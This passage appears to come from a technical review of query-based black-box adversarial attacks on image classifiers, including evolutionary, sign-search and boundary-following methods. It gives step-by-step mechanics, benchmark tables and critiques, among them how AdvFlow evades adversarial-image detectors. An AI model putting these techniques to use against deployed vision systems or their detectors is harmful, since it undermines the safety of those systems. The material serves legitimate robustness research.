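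where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. If the entries of δ_z are independent with variance σ², the covariance matrix of the pixel changes is σ²JJᵀ. Suppose a flow for two pixels has J = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1]. Then JJᵀ = [1.25, 1; 1, 1.25], and the two pixels change together with a correlation of 0.8. The flow thus supplies from the start the kind of correlation that full CMA-ES would have to learn from queries. But it learned this correlation from ordinary images, without any information about the classifier.

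Dolatabadi and colleagues compared AdvFlow with 𝒩ATTACK, a similar NES attack whose pixel changes are independent before projection. They also tested the bandits attack and SimBA, which adds or subtracts a step along one fixed direction at a time. Each attack could make at most 10,000 queries. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with the mean number of queries calculated only over images for which all four attacks succeeded. The last three classifiers use different forms of adversarial training.

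| Classifier | AdvFlow: success | 𝒩ATTACK: success | Bandits: success | SimBA: success | AdvFlow: queries | 𝒩ATTACK: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.42% | 100% | 98.81% | 99.99% | 949 | 238 |
| "Free" training | 41.21% | 38.97% | 37.12% | 35.52% | 422 | 875 |
| "Fast" training | 40.22% | 36.90% | 36.60% | 35.07% | 437 | 973 |
| Training with rotations | 40.67% | 38.04% | 37.73% | 35.63% | 425 | 942 |

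AdvFlow needed four times as many queries as 𝒩ATTACK on the normal classifier, but about half as many on the adversarially trained ones. This is probably because fine pixel noise easily fools a normal classifier, and the flow rarely produces such noise. Adversarial training removes much of this weakness, so broader changes that follow the shapes in the image work better. SimBA needed about as few queries as AdvFlow on the adversarially trained classifiers, but it succeeded on fewer images.

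The flow also helped AdvFlow evade detectors of adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, one detector's area under the ROC curve (50% for guessing, 100% for perfect detection) was 97.95% for 𝒩ATTACK's images and 66.85% for AdvFlow's. It rose to 99.50% when AdvFlow used a flow with random weights instead of the trained one. The random flow also correlates the pixels, so what the trained flow has learned about real images matters. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the gaps were smaller, and one of the three detectors did slightly better against AdvFlow than against 𝒩ATTACK.

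### A label-only search without evolution

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LGC, an attack that searches a latent space without an evolution strategy and uses only the classifier's predicted label. LGC relies on an autoencoder, in which an encoder network E compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder network G rebuilds the image from that vector.

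The decoder loses detail, so its output is blurrier than the photograph even when the latent vector has not changed. LGC therefore submits

x₀ + G(z) − G(E(x₀)),

the original photograph plus the difference between two decoded images. Suppose the decoder renders a pixel of brightness 0.60 as 0.55, and a change to the latent vector raises this to 0.57. LGC submits 0.62, which contains the change of 0.02 without the decoder's error of 0.05. When Khine and colleagues submitted the decoded image directly, the results were blurred and had distorted colours.

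The search follows CGBA but draws the semicircles in latent space. At each boundary point, it queries the classifier at small random steps from that point to estimate the boundary's normal direction. It then moves along a semicircle towards the original latent vector until it meets the boundary again, at a point no further from the original than the last one. The table gives the mean L2 norm of the perturbations in untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers after 10,000 queries, over 200 images per network.

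| Network | LGC | CGBA | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.38 | 9.45 | 4.66 | 4.72 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.32 | 8.28 | 3.71 | 3.25 |
| VGG-16 | 3.08 | 3.57 | 2.55 | 2.29 |
| Vision transformer | 3.10 | 1.71 | 4.61 | 4.30 |

LGC performs best on two networks. On the transformer, its perturbation is 81% larger than CGBA's, which Khine and colleagues call a marginal difference. They argue that LGC's images still look better, and two computed measures of visual similarity support this, but they did not test it with human viewers. CGBA does poorly on ResNet-50 and well on the transformer, as Duwe and colleagues also found.

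LGC's advantage is clearest early in the search. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, its mean perturbation norm was 7.31, compared with 23.05 for CGBA. On the transformer, LGC was also ahead after 1,000 queries, at 11.04 compared with 13.22, but CGBA had caught up by 2,500. Compressing the search space seems to speed up the early search but limit how small the perturbation can become.

In targeted attacks, LGC did best on all four networks after 10,000 queries. The paper reports a sixfold reduction on ResNet-50, from 77.88 with CGBA to 12.85 with LGC, but CGBA did very badly on that network, and HopSkipJump reached 21.63. The targeted version may also use more than labels. If the encoded target image loses its target label, the attack adjusts the vector with a gradient method that lowers a cross-entropy loss, and the paper does not specify which classifier supplies the gradient.

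Khine and colleagues explain LGC's efficiency partly with a theorem. If the latent vector has k numbers, the set of differences between two decoded images has at most 2k dimensions, while the set of decoded images has at most k. But in an attack on a given photograph, one of the two decoded images is fixed, so the set of images that LGC can reach is, apart from clipping, a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs and still has at most k dimensions. The benefit more likely comes from removing the decoder's errors. That step doesn't depend on the semicircles, so an evolution strategy could search the same latent vectors.

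### Does the image still show class c?

EvoSeed and the GAN search take an image's label only from the prompt, so their success rates depend on whether the generator followed it. AdvFlow and LGC avoid this problem because they start from photographs with known labels.

EvoSeed's test for success differs from its definition of an adversarial example. Kotyan and colleagues define one as an image for which the classifier's label differs from that of an "oracle", which represents the true label as people see it. The attack stops when the classifier's label differs from c. If the prompt for a cat produces a dog and the classifier labels it "dog", the attack counts as a success even though the classifier is right.

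The search favors images that no longer show class c, because the fitness rewards a low probability for c, and a correct classifier should give these images a low probability. Even a perfect classifier could therefore appear easy to fool. Suppose one in every 1,000 seeds near the starting seed gives an image that does not show c. An attack that tried 2,800 independent seeds would find at least one such image 94% of the time. The tries are not independent, since nearby seeds give similar images, but CMA-ES also finds low probabilities more often than random sampling would.

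Kotyan and colleagues checked how well their generators and classifiers agree before an attack. On images from random seeds, the four classifiers gave the requested label 92% to 97% of the time. The remaining cases include both classifier and generator mistakes. These failures do not directly affect the success rate, because EvoSeed starts only from images that the classifier labels as requested. But the generator can still produce images that do not show the requested class c, and one such image within reach of a starting seed is enough for the search to succeed. One of the paper's examples shows a person whose gender differs from the prompt.

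The transfer results offer some indirect reassurance, because a picture that clearly no longer shows c should lose that label on other accurate classifiers too. Only 15.02% of the images found against the standard classifier also fooled the L2-trained one, so probably no more than a fifth of them had clearly changed class. The same reasoning gives a weaker limit of around 40% for the images found against the L2-trained classifier. This test could miss ambiguous pictures, since the second classifier might still label them c.

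Image-quality scores do not help, because they do not measure whether an image matches its prompt. A sharp, realistic image of a dog improves the FID of a collection even if the prompt was for a cat.

Neither group reports that people systematically checked the images. Kotyan and colleagues write that their images do not change human perception, but give no human labels. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that all their generated images were correctly classifiable by the human eye, but do not describe how they established this. Their experiments generated about 11 million images, which would take one person 127 days to view at one second each without a break. Their search also does not limit how far a vector may drift from the values on which the GAN was trained. In addition, f₁ rewards images that leave the classifier undecided, and these may be unclear to people as well.

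Raters who do not know the prompt could provide a useful estimate by labeling a few hundred successful images, mixed with unattacked images to show how often the generator fails without an attack. If they chose c for 85% of the images counted as successes in EvoSeed's 97.03% success rate, that rate would fall to about 82%.

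## Genetic algorithms and differential evolution for changing few pixels

A sparse attack limits how many pixels change (the L0 norm) but usually not how much each one changes. The attacker must decide which pixels to alter and what colours to give them. There are 9.3 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 32 by 32 image. Other evolutionary algorithms handle this discrete choice more naturally than CMA-ES does.

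### Why a Gaussian search fits badly

A Gaussian sample over all the pixel values changes practically every pixel. The attacker could keep only the five largest changes, but on a 32 by 32 image, two such random candidates share a pixel only about 2% of the time. With a population of 25, CMA-ES averages the best 12 candidates, so the mean would change nearly 60 pixels.

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) argues for this reason that CMA-ES suits dense attacks, which may change every pixel. It also reports that reducing the changes found by dense label-only attacks to a few pixels does not work well.

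Describing a pixel by its coordinates leaves far fewer variables, but averaging good candidates can still produce a bad one. Suppose that changing the pixel at (3, 4) almost fools the classifier, and so does changing the one at (29, 28). Their average is (16, 16), a pixel in the middle of the image that may have no effect. An algorithm that keeps whole candidates can keep both good pixels.

### Differential evolution and the One Pixel Attack

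Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, describe each candidate by five numbers: two coordinates and the new red, green and blue values. Their search method, differential evolution, starts with 400 random candidates. In every generation it builds one child for each candidate from three randomly chosen members a, b and c of the population:

child = a + 0.5(b − c).

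For example, take

a = (10, 20, 200, 30, 40)

b = (18, 12, 120, 90, 240)

c = (14, 16, 60, 110, 200).

The difference b − c is (4, −4, 60, −20, 40). Adding half of it to a gives the child (12, 18, 230, 20, 60), which turns the pixel at (12, 18) a strong red. The child then competes only with the candidate it was built to replace. If that candidate gives the target class a probability of 0.12 and the child gives it 0.19, the child survives. (The formula printed in the paper adds b and c, which would soon push the coordinates off the image. This is presumably a misprint, since the standard formula subtracts them.)

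Each child competes with one candidate rather than with the whole population, so a mediocre candidate in one corner of the image can survive while better ones develop elsewhere. The steps also adapt without a separate rule, because their covariance is half that of the population. They shrink as the candidates converge and are longer in directions where the candidates remain spread out. CMA-ES has to maintain a covariance matrix to get a similar effect.

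Su and colleagues ran the search for at most 100 generations on three CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives untargeted success rates with one changed pixel. The rates for differential evolution are based on 500 images per network.

| Images and search method | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle images, differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
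| Kaggle images, random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Original CIFAR-10 images, differential evolution | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

The 68.36% in the paper's abstract is the average of the first row, and it was measured under conditions that favoured the attack. The Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 includes images modified by rotation, blurring or bad pixels. Su and colleagues also attacked images that the networks already misclassified and treated the network's own label as the true one, so changing a wrong label to the right one could count as a success. They ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each wrong class, and counted the image as a success if any of them worked.

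On the original images, they attacked only correctly classified ones, as did *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), and the average fell to about 30%. Excluding misclassified images cannot explain most of this fall. The all-convolutional network labelled 86.94% of the Kaggle images correctly, so even if every misclassified image had counted as a success, the attack would still have succeeded on 64% of the correctly classified ones. The cleaner images probably explain more of the fall, although the researchers also made small changes to two of the networks.

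Targeted attacks succeeded for 17% to 23% of image-target pairs on the Kaggle images and for 4% to 6% on the original images, where the search was also shorter. Allowing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate for the all-convolutional network on Kaggle images from 68.71% to 86.53%.

Changing one pixel caused AlexNet to misclassify 16.04% of 150 ImageNet images. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023) note in *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* that the attack succeeded mainly on images where the classifier's confidence was already low.

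Differential evolution's advantage over random search is hard to judge because the paper describes the random search as 100 tries per image but also states that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. With only 100 tries, the baseline would be very weak. A better baseline would set each of the 1,024 pixels in turn to each of the eight colours in which every channel is at either zero or full brightness. This would take 8,192 queries and test all nine targets at once, while differential evolution averaged between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations on these networks.

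Because differential evolution keeps separate candidates, it can also be used to map an image's vulnerable regions. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this by finding one-pixel adversarial examples spread across the image.

### Selection, crossover and mutation in GenAttack

Genetic algorithms add crossover, which combines parts of two candidates. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used one for targeted attacks that see the classifier's probabilities. Their attack has an L∞ bound and changes nearly every pixel, but the same operations also work on discrete choices. With a population of six, one generation works as follows:

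1. Compute each candidate's fitness, log p_t − log(1 − p_t), where p_t is the probability of the target class.
2. Copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation.
3. For each of the five other places, draw two parents, choosing fitter candidates more often.
4. Build a child by taking each value from one parent or the other.
5. Add random noise to a few of the child's values and clip the result to the bound.

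Suppose each pixel value can change by at most 0.05, and two parents change four values by (0.05, −0.02, 0.01, −0.05) and (−0.03, −0.05, 0.04, 0.02). A child that takes its third change from the second parent and the rest from the first is (0.05, −0.02, 0.04, −0.05). If mutation then subtracts 0.04 from the second change, giving −0.06, clipping raises it to −0.05. Crossover helps when different parts of the image contribute separately to the result, because a child can then inherit a good part from each parent.

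The paper's crossover formula cannot be right as printed. It takes a value from the first parent with probability F₁/(F₁ + F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are the parents' fitness values. Fitness is negative whenever p_t is below one half, as it is for nearly every candidate that has not yet succeeded. With F₁ = −2 and F₂ = −6, the first parent is better but would supply only a quarter of the values. The code presumably uses a different weighting.

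Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time. They set GenAttack's bound to match ZOO's average L∞ distortion. The medians they report cover only successful attacks.

| Images | ZOO: success | ZOO: median queries | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 |
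| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 |

GenAttack needed more than 2,000 times fewer queries than ZOO on the small images and about 236 times fewer on ImageNet, where ZOO's median covers only the 18 out of 100 images that it could fool. Part of the ImageNet gain came from evolving a 96 by 96 grid and enlarging it by bilinear interpolation. GenAttack also reduced its mutation settings whenever progress stalled. Without the smaller grid and these reductions, its median was 97,493 queries.

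The paper also reports 25% fewer queries than the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, based on a median of 14,737 for NES. Ilyas and colleagues reported 11,550 on the same network with the same bound. Using their figure, the reduction would be 4%, which is too small to matter with 100 test images.

### EvoBA as a simple baseline

*EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) proposes a sparse attack simple enough to serve as a baseline. It picks a random pixel in the original image and makes, say, 15 copies of the image, each with a different random colour at that pixel. It keeps the copy with the lowest probability for the true class, and the next generation does the same to that copy at another random pixel. The attack needs only the top label and its probability, which suits services that return partial scores.

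The best child replaces the parent even when the child scores worse, and the algorithm never restores a changed pixel. The number of changed pixels therefore grows by about one per generation until the label changes. The published averages are consistent with this. On ImageNet, the attack used an average of 1,242 queries, or about 83 generations of 15 queries each, and changed an average of 247 values, or about 82 pixels with three values each.

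A larger generation finds a better colour for each pixel but uses more queries. On MNIST, with 10 children per generation, the attack took an average of 301 queries and changed 29 pixels, while with 40 children it took 894 queries and changed 22.

EvoBA succeeded against ResNet-50 on all 50 ImageNet images tested, with limits of 1,000 changed values and 10,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, Ilie and colleagues ran EvoBA against the same network as SimBA, an attack designed to keep the L2 norm of the perturbation small. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

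| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Mean queries | Values changed | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoBA | 179 | 17.7 | 1.82 |
| SimBA | 207 | 99.5 | 1.73 |

Each attack did better on the norm it was designed for. EvoBA's query count comes from 2,000 images and SimBA's from only 50, so the small difference between them is weak evidence that either attack needs fewer queries.

### Label-only sparse attacks

A label-only attacker has no score for comparing colours, so SparseEvo (Vo et al.) searches only over which pixels to change. For a targeted attack, it takes the original image and a starting image that already has the target label. Each candidate is a mask with one bit per pixel, where 0 means the original pixel and 1 means the pixel from the starting image. A mask of all ones already succeeds, and the search tries to turn as many ones as possible into zeros without losing the target label.

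Each step of SparseEvo combines the best mask with two others, then mutates a fixed fraction of the 1 bits in the result. The new mask replaces the worst one in the population if it has better fitness. In one example, SparseEvo changed 78 of 50,176 pixels to make a classifier label a traffic light as a street sign. Vo and colleagues report that SparseEvo needs far fewer queries than Pointwise, an earlier attack that greedily tries to restore pixels to their original values.

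Fixing the colours greatly reduces the search space but makes the result depend on the starting image. If turning a pixel bright red would fool the classifier, the attack cannot make that change when the starting image is grey at that point.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) try to improve on SparseEvo in *RLGPA* by varying how many pixels the attack restores at once. Early on, it can restore large groups because many changes are unnecessary. Near the end, restoring a large group usually loses the adversarial label, so the attack needs to test smaller ones. RLGPA trains a small neural network with reinforcement learning to choose the group size and the order of testing.

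In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that could change at most 1% of the pixels (about ten), RLGPA succeeded on 61% of images, SparseEvo on 25% and Pointwise on none. On ImageNet, with a limit of 0.5% (about 250 pixels), RLGPA's success rate was 75.5% against ResNet-50 and 73.0% against a vision transformer. The comparison rates, presumably SparseEvo's, were 29.0% and 15.5%.

Some of RLGPA's advantage over SparseEvo comes from what its planner learned in earlier attacks. In one test, the median number of changed values fell from 165 to 23 after the planner had learned from 40 images. SparseEvo starts afresh on every image, so RLGPA's advantage should be smaller when an attacker has only one image to alter.

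### Trading changed pixels against success

A multi-objective attack looks for the best result at each number of changed pixels instead of fixing that number in advance. Pixel-MOO, by Bartlett and colleagues, minimises the number of changed pixels together with a second quantity. This quantity is the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities until the label changes, and the negative of the highest probability after that.

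One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Consider four candidates:

| Candidate | Changed pixels | Classification objective |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 | 0.30 |
| C | 8 | −0.55 |
| D | 10 | −0.40 |

C dominates D because it changes fewer pixels and fools the classifier with more confidence. None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three rank ahead of D. Keeping A and B is useful even though neither fools the classifier yet, because further changes may turn them into sparser solutions than C.

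Pixel-MOO represents each candidate as a list of changed pixels. It varies a candidate by adding entries, deleting one, or altering colours with differential evolution, each with probability one third. Deletion lets it remove changes that contribute nothing, which EvoBA cannot do. In a preliminary study on five networks, Pixel-MOO always found an adversarial image within its budget. It changed fewer pixels than a version that optimised only the classification objective, but needed more generations.

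A few changed pixels can still be conspicuous if their colours clash with their surroundings. *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023) therefore addresses the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes together.

### Matching the search method to the problem

GenAttack can be compared directly with the full CMA-ES attack of Meunier and colleagues because both used random targets and the same network and bound. Both succeeded on every image, but CMA-ES needed a median of 4,692 queries, less than half of GenAttack's median. The algorithm may not account for the whole gap, since the images differed and GenAttack searched 27,648 variables while CMA-ES probably searched 7,500. But the result gives no reason to prefer a genetic algorithm when the attacker may change every pixel slightly.

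It is less clear whether CMA-ES suits the one-pixel problem. Su and colleagues suggest that it might improve on their success rates, but they did not test this. With five variables and default settings, CMA-ES would need only about 100 queries to learn most of its covariance matrix. But good pixels may lie far apart, so the attacker would probably have to restart the search from many positions.

CMA-ES is least suited to optimizing a mask over thousands of pixels. An attacker could evolve the probability of changing each pixel, much as Meunier and colleagues evolved the probability of each sign. But an ImageNet mask has 50,176 entries, and even separable CMA-ES would be slow to learn a variance for each one.

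Sparse attacks do not always need a population either. *Sparse-RS* (2020) argues that random search is ideally suited to them because it can handle combinatorial constraints that are hard even for attacks with access to the gradient. Sparse-RS uses the classifier's scores, so Zhou and colleagues left it out of their comparison of label-only attacks.

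## Other attacks that query the classifier

The main alternatives to CMA-ES estimate gradients, flip the signs of whole blocks of the perturbation, or follow the decision boundary. Several of them have lower reported query counts than CMA-ES.

### Gradients and signs from scores

ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), published in 2017, estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time by central finite differences, using two queries per value. A full gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image takes 2 × 150,528 = 301,056 queries, so 10,000 queries cover only 3.3% of the values. ZOO therefore updates small random batches of values instead of computing the full gradient before each update. It still needed a median of over two million queries in the comparison with GenAttack.

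The bandits attack keeps a rough running estimate v of the whole gradient and corrects it with two queries per step. The NES attack instead uses 50 queries to make a new estimate at each step, although the gradient changes little when the picture moves slightly. To correct v, the bandits attack draws a random direction u and measures the loss a short way along v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small number. If the loss is higher along v + δu, v shifts towards u, and otherwise it shifts away. The picture then moves in the direction of v. With 10,000 queries, the bandits attack can make 5,000 corrections, while NES can take 200 steps.

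The parsimonious attack sets every value of the perturbation to +ε or −ε and searches for the best pattern of signs, without estimating a gradient. It starts with large blocks, flips the sign of one block per query, and keeps the flips that help, though it can reverse them later. When no flip helps any more, it divides the blocks into smaller ones and continues.

On a 224 by 224 image, blocks of 32 by 32 pixels give 147 possible flips across the three colour channels. Blocks of 16 by 16 give 588, and blocks of 8 by 8 give 2,352. Testing every flip once at all three sizes takes 3,087 queries. To use fewer, the attack first tests the blocks that looked most promising earlier.

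### Square Attack

Square Attack also searches over patterns of +ε and −ε, but its blocks can lie anywhere and overlap. Under an L∞ bound it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and give each stripe a random sign in each colour channel.
2. Choose a square at a random position and draw a new sign for each colour channel of the square.
3. Submit the result, and keep the change if the margin of the true class falls.
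4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule.

In a 224 by 224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the width falls to 35 pixels after 10 queries, 18 after 200 and about 3 after 8,000.

This procedure is close to a (1+1)-ES, but it uses squares instead of Gaussian noise and a fixed schedule instead of a step size that adapts to success.

The shape of the changes matters a lot. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several versions on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05 and 1,000 images. Every version started from stripes and succeeded on all the images.

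| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Independent | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour channel | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | 73 | 11 |

The mean number of queries fell by a factor of more than five, even though the rule for accepting a change stayed the same throughout. The stripes help less, since starting the final version from independent random signs instead raised its mean from 73 to 91 queries.

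Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage of squares to the small filters in the network's first layer. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the whole filter. Among shapes of the same area, a 3 by 3 filter fits in 16 positions inside a 6 by 6 square, 14 inside a 4 by 9 rectangle, and 10 inside a 3 by 12 strip.

Their convergence proof covers only a variant with independent signs and no bound on the perturbation. It does not extend to squares with one sign per channel, because the gradient's effects can cancel out within such a square. For example, they cancel within any 2 by 2 square if the gradient alternates like a checkerboard.

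Like CMA-ES, Square Attack does not need a useful gradient. This helps against gradient masking, where a network's gradients are a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 2.5, accuracy was 36.0% under white-box PGD with 100 restarts, 32.4% under the bandits attack and 2.4% under Square Attack.

### Square Attack and CMA-ES

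Andriushchenko and colleagues report untargeted results for three ImageNet classifiers at ε = 0.05, with a budget of 10,000 queries. Their query counts include only successful attacks.

| Network | Square Attack: failures | Mean | Median | Full CMA-ES: failures | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 0.8% | 630 | 259 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 0.0% | 270 | 143 |
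| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 | 0.1% | 219 | 107 |

The median of 1 query on VGG-16 means the stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the mean on Inception-v3 is about 226 queries for Square Attack and 705 for CMA-ES.

Square Attack and CMA-ES were not compared under identical conditions. Andriushchenko and colleagues copied the CMA-ES figures from Meunier and colleagues, who had used 10,000 images, but ran Square Attack on 1,000. The CMA-ES figures for Inception-v3 also come from attacks that maximised cross-entropy, while Square Attack minimised the margin. With the margin loss, CMA-ES averaged about 490 queries per successful attack on that network.

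Both groups also tested the bandits attack on Inception-v3, which gives a rough idea of how much their conditions differ. One found a 3.4% failure rate and a mean of 957 queries, and the other found 4.9% and 995. Differences of this size could explain the half-point gap in failure rate between Square Attack and CMA-ES, but they are much too small to explain why CMA-ES's mean query count is still 2.5 times Square Attack's after the change of loss. Square Attack therefore probably needs fewer queries in this setting, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

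Square Attack also needed fewer queries than CMA-ES in targeted attacks. On Inception-v3, with random targets and a budget of 100,000 queries, both attacks succeeded on every image. Square Attack needed 4,584 queries on average and CMA-ES needed 6,662, a figure again copied from Meunier and colleagues. Here Square Attack used the cross-entropy loss too, because the margin loss worked less well. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the strongest rival class keeps changing during a targeted attack, so that successive changes to the image cancel out.

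Square Attack is less dominant under an L2 bound. In targeted attacks with a bound of 5 and up to 60,000 queries, it failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 24.5% for bandits and 25.5% for SimBA.

### Following the boundary with labels

The Boundary Attack creates each candidate in its random walk by taking a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the original image roughly constant, and then a small step towards the original. The attack accepts every candidate that the classifier still mislabels. It adjusts its step sizes based on the results but doesn't learn which directions are promising.

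HopSkipJump uses the labels to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. At a boundary point, it submits B pictures, each a tiny distance away in a random direction u_b, and computes

v = Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b,

where φ_b is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and φ̄ is the average of these values. It then moves along v and returns to the boundary by binary search, as EvolBA does.

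With 100 labels and 150,528 values, the cosine of the angle between v and the true normal is about 0.02, even if the boundary is flat. A paired NES estimate from 100 scores does no better, at about 0.018, because each pair uses two queries to measure one direction. Labels at the boundary are therefore about as informative as paired scores. The label-only attacker needs more queries because it must first reach the boundary and then return to it after every step.

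By default, HopSkipJump uses 100√t queries for its estimate at step t. A budget of 10,000 queries then allows only about 28 steps, even without counting the binary searches.

CGBA estimates the normal in a similar way but follows a curved path. It draws a semicircle whose diameter joins the original to the current boundary point, and bends it towards the estimated normal. If d is the length of the diameter, a point seen from the original at an angle θ to the diameter is at distance

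d cos θ.

Every point along the arc is therefore closer to the original than the current boundary point. The arc leads from the misclassified region to the correctly labelled original, so it must cross the boundary, and binary search can find a crossing. A crossing at 20 degrees reduces the distance to the original by 6%, and one at 40 degrees by 23%. How far the attack gets along the arc depends on the accuracy of the normal and the shape of the boundary.

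The Triangle Attack saves the queries that CGBA spends on the normal. It picks a random plane through the original and the current adversarial image, using low-frequency patterns, and proposes a third point in that plane. If the triangle has angle β at the original and α at the new point, the law of sines gives

new distance = d × sin(α + β) / sin α.

If α, the angle at the new point, is 90 degrees, the new distance is d cos β and the point lies on CGBA's semicircle. With β = 20 degrees, α = 100 degrees reduces the distance by 12%, while α = 80 degrees leaves it unchanged. The attack increases α after successes and decreases it after failures, so it takes larger risks while it is succeeding.

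TtBA (2025), like some earlier attacks, estimates the normal to the decision boundary. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TtBA mixes the current perturbation direction with the estimated normal. The attack updates this direction using a "two-third" rule and checks the boundary's curvature to help it escape when it gets stuck.

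### Searching for signs with labels

RayS (2020) brings the search over patterns of signs to attackers who see only labels. For a pattern d in which every entry is +1 or −1, it measures

g(d) = the smallest r for which the classifier mislabels x + r d.

The attacker can rank patterns by this distance, although measuring it takes several queries. RayS starts with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole image. It then flips the signs in one half of the pattern, then in the other half, then in each quarter and so on, keeping each flip that lowers g(d). The attack succeeds once g(d) is at most ε.

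ADBA (2025) saves queries by comparing patterns directly instead of measuring each distance precisely. It makes two candidates, flipping one block for the first and the neighbouring block for the second, and submits both at the current distance r. If only one fools the classifier, ADBA keeps that one. If both do, it reduces r until one fails or it reaches a step limit, such as eight.

Liu and colleagues extend this approach in DPAttack. Their attack starts from noise whose strength at each frequency follows that of the original image and keeps only the sign of each noise value, which takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary along such a pattern was 0.069, compared with 0.318 for uniform noise and 0.339 for ADBA's starting direction. DPAttack then flips whole runs of equal signs in the pattern, whereas RayS and ADBA divide the image without regard to it.

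The table gives untargeted success rates on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, over 200 images. DPAttack chooses its block size separately for each image.

| Query budget | HopSkipJump | TtBA | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 19.0% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 32.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
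| 5,000 | 21.0% | 67.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack has a large lead over ADBA at small query budgets, but at 1,000 queries it succeeds on only eight more images. HopSkipJump's success rate hardly changes between 500 and 5,000 queries, which suggests that the attack was stuck or that its settings did not suit an L∞ bound.

With a budget of 5,000 queries, DPAttack has a median of 39, compared with 143 in the earlier table for CMA-ES, which uses the classifier's scores. DPAttack doesn't use scores, and neither does random tiled noise. When Qiu and colleagues tested tiled noise on the same architecture with the same bound, it fooled the classifier on at least half of the images within 21 queries. DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% within 20. The images differ, so this does not show that tiled noise is better, but tiled noise would be a demanding baseline for an attack designed for small budgets.

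The new starting pattern and the new search seem to help only when used together. On a vision transformer with 500 queries, ADBA succeeded on 75.5% of images with its usual start and search. Replacing either one alone left the rate unchanged, but replacing both raised it to 85.5%. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network with 1,000 queries, two versions of DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% and 50.5% of images, compared with 45.0% for ADBA.

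### What the theory of sign flipping establishes

Liu and colleagues argue that sign-flipping attacks approximate the sign of the true gradient, the direction used by the fast one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Their first theorem concerns m sign patterns drawn independently at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of them has a cosine of at least ζ with the gradient if

m ≥ −ln(δ) exp(C n ζ²),

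where n is the number of values and C is a constant of at least 1.

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. With C = 1, a 50% chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 requires about 1.5 × 10¹³ queries. (The paper prints this as 1.5¹³, which is only 195.) The bound is loose, but if all gradient values have the same size, a direct calculation still gives about 50 million queries. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a lot of queries and point out that an attack needs only partial agreement with the gradient. They cite evidence from SignHunter, a score-based sign search, that an attack can reach success rates above 70% by getting the signs of the top 20% to 30% of gradient values right.

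Another theorem is that the new starting pattern agrees with the gradient's sign more often than chance. It assumes that the classifier is most sensitive to the frequencies at which the image varies most. Measurements on ResNet-50 only partly support this assumption. The correlation between variation and sensitivity is above 0.9 in the two colour-difference channels but 0.03 in the brightness channel, where the classifiers are most sensitive. The pattern still starts close to the boundary on ResNet-50, so the theorem may not fully explain why.

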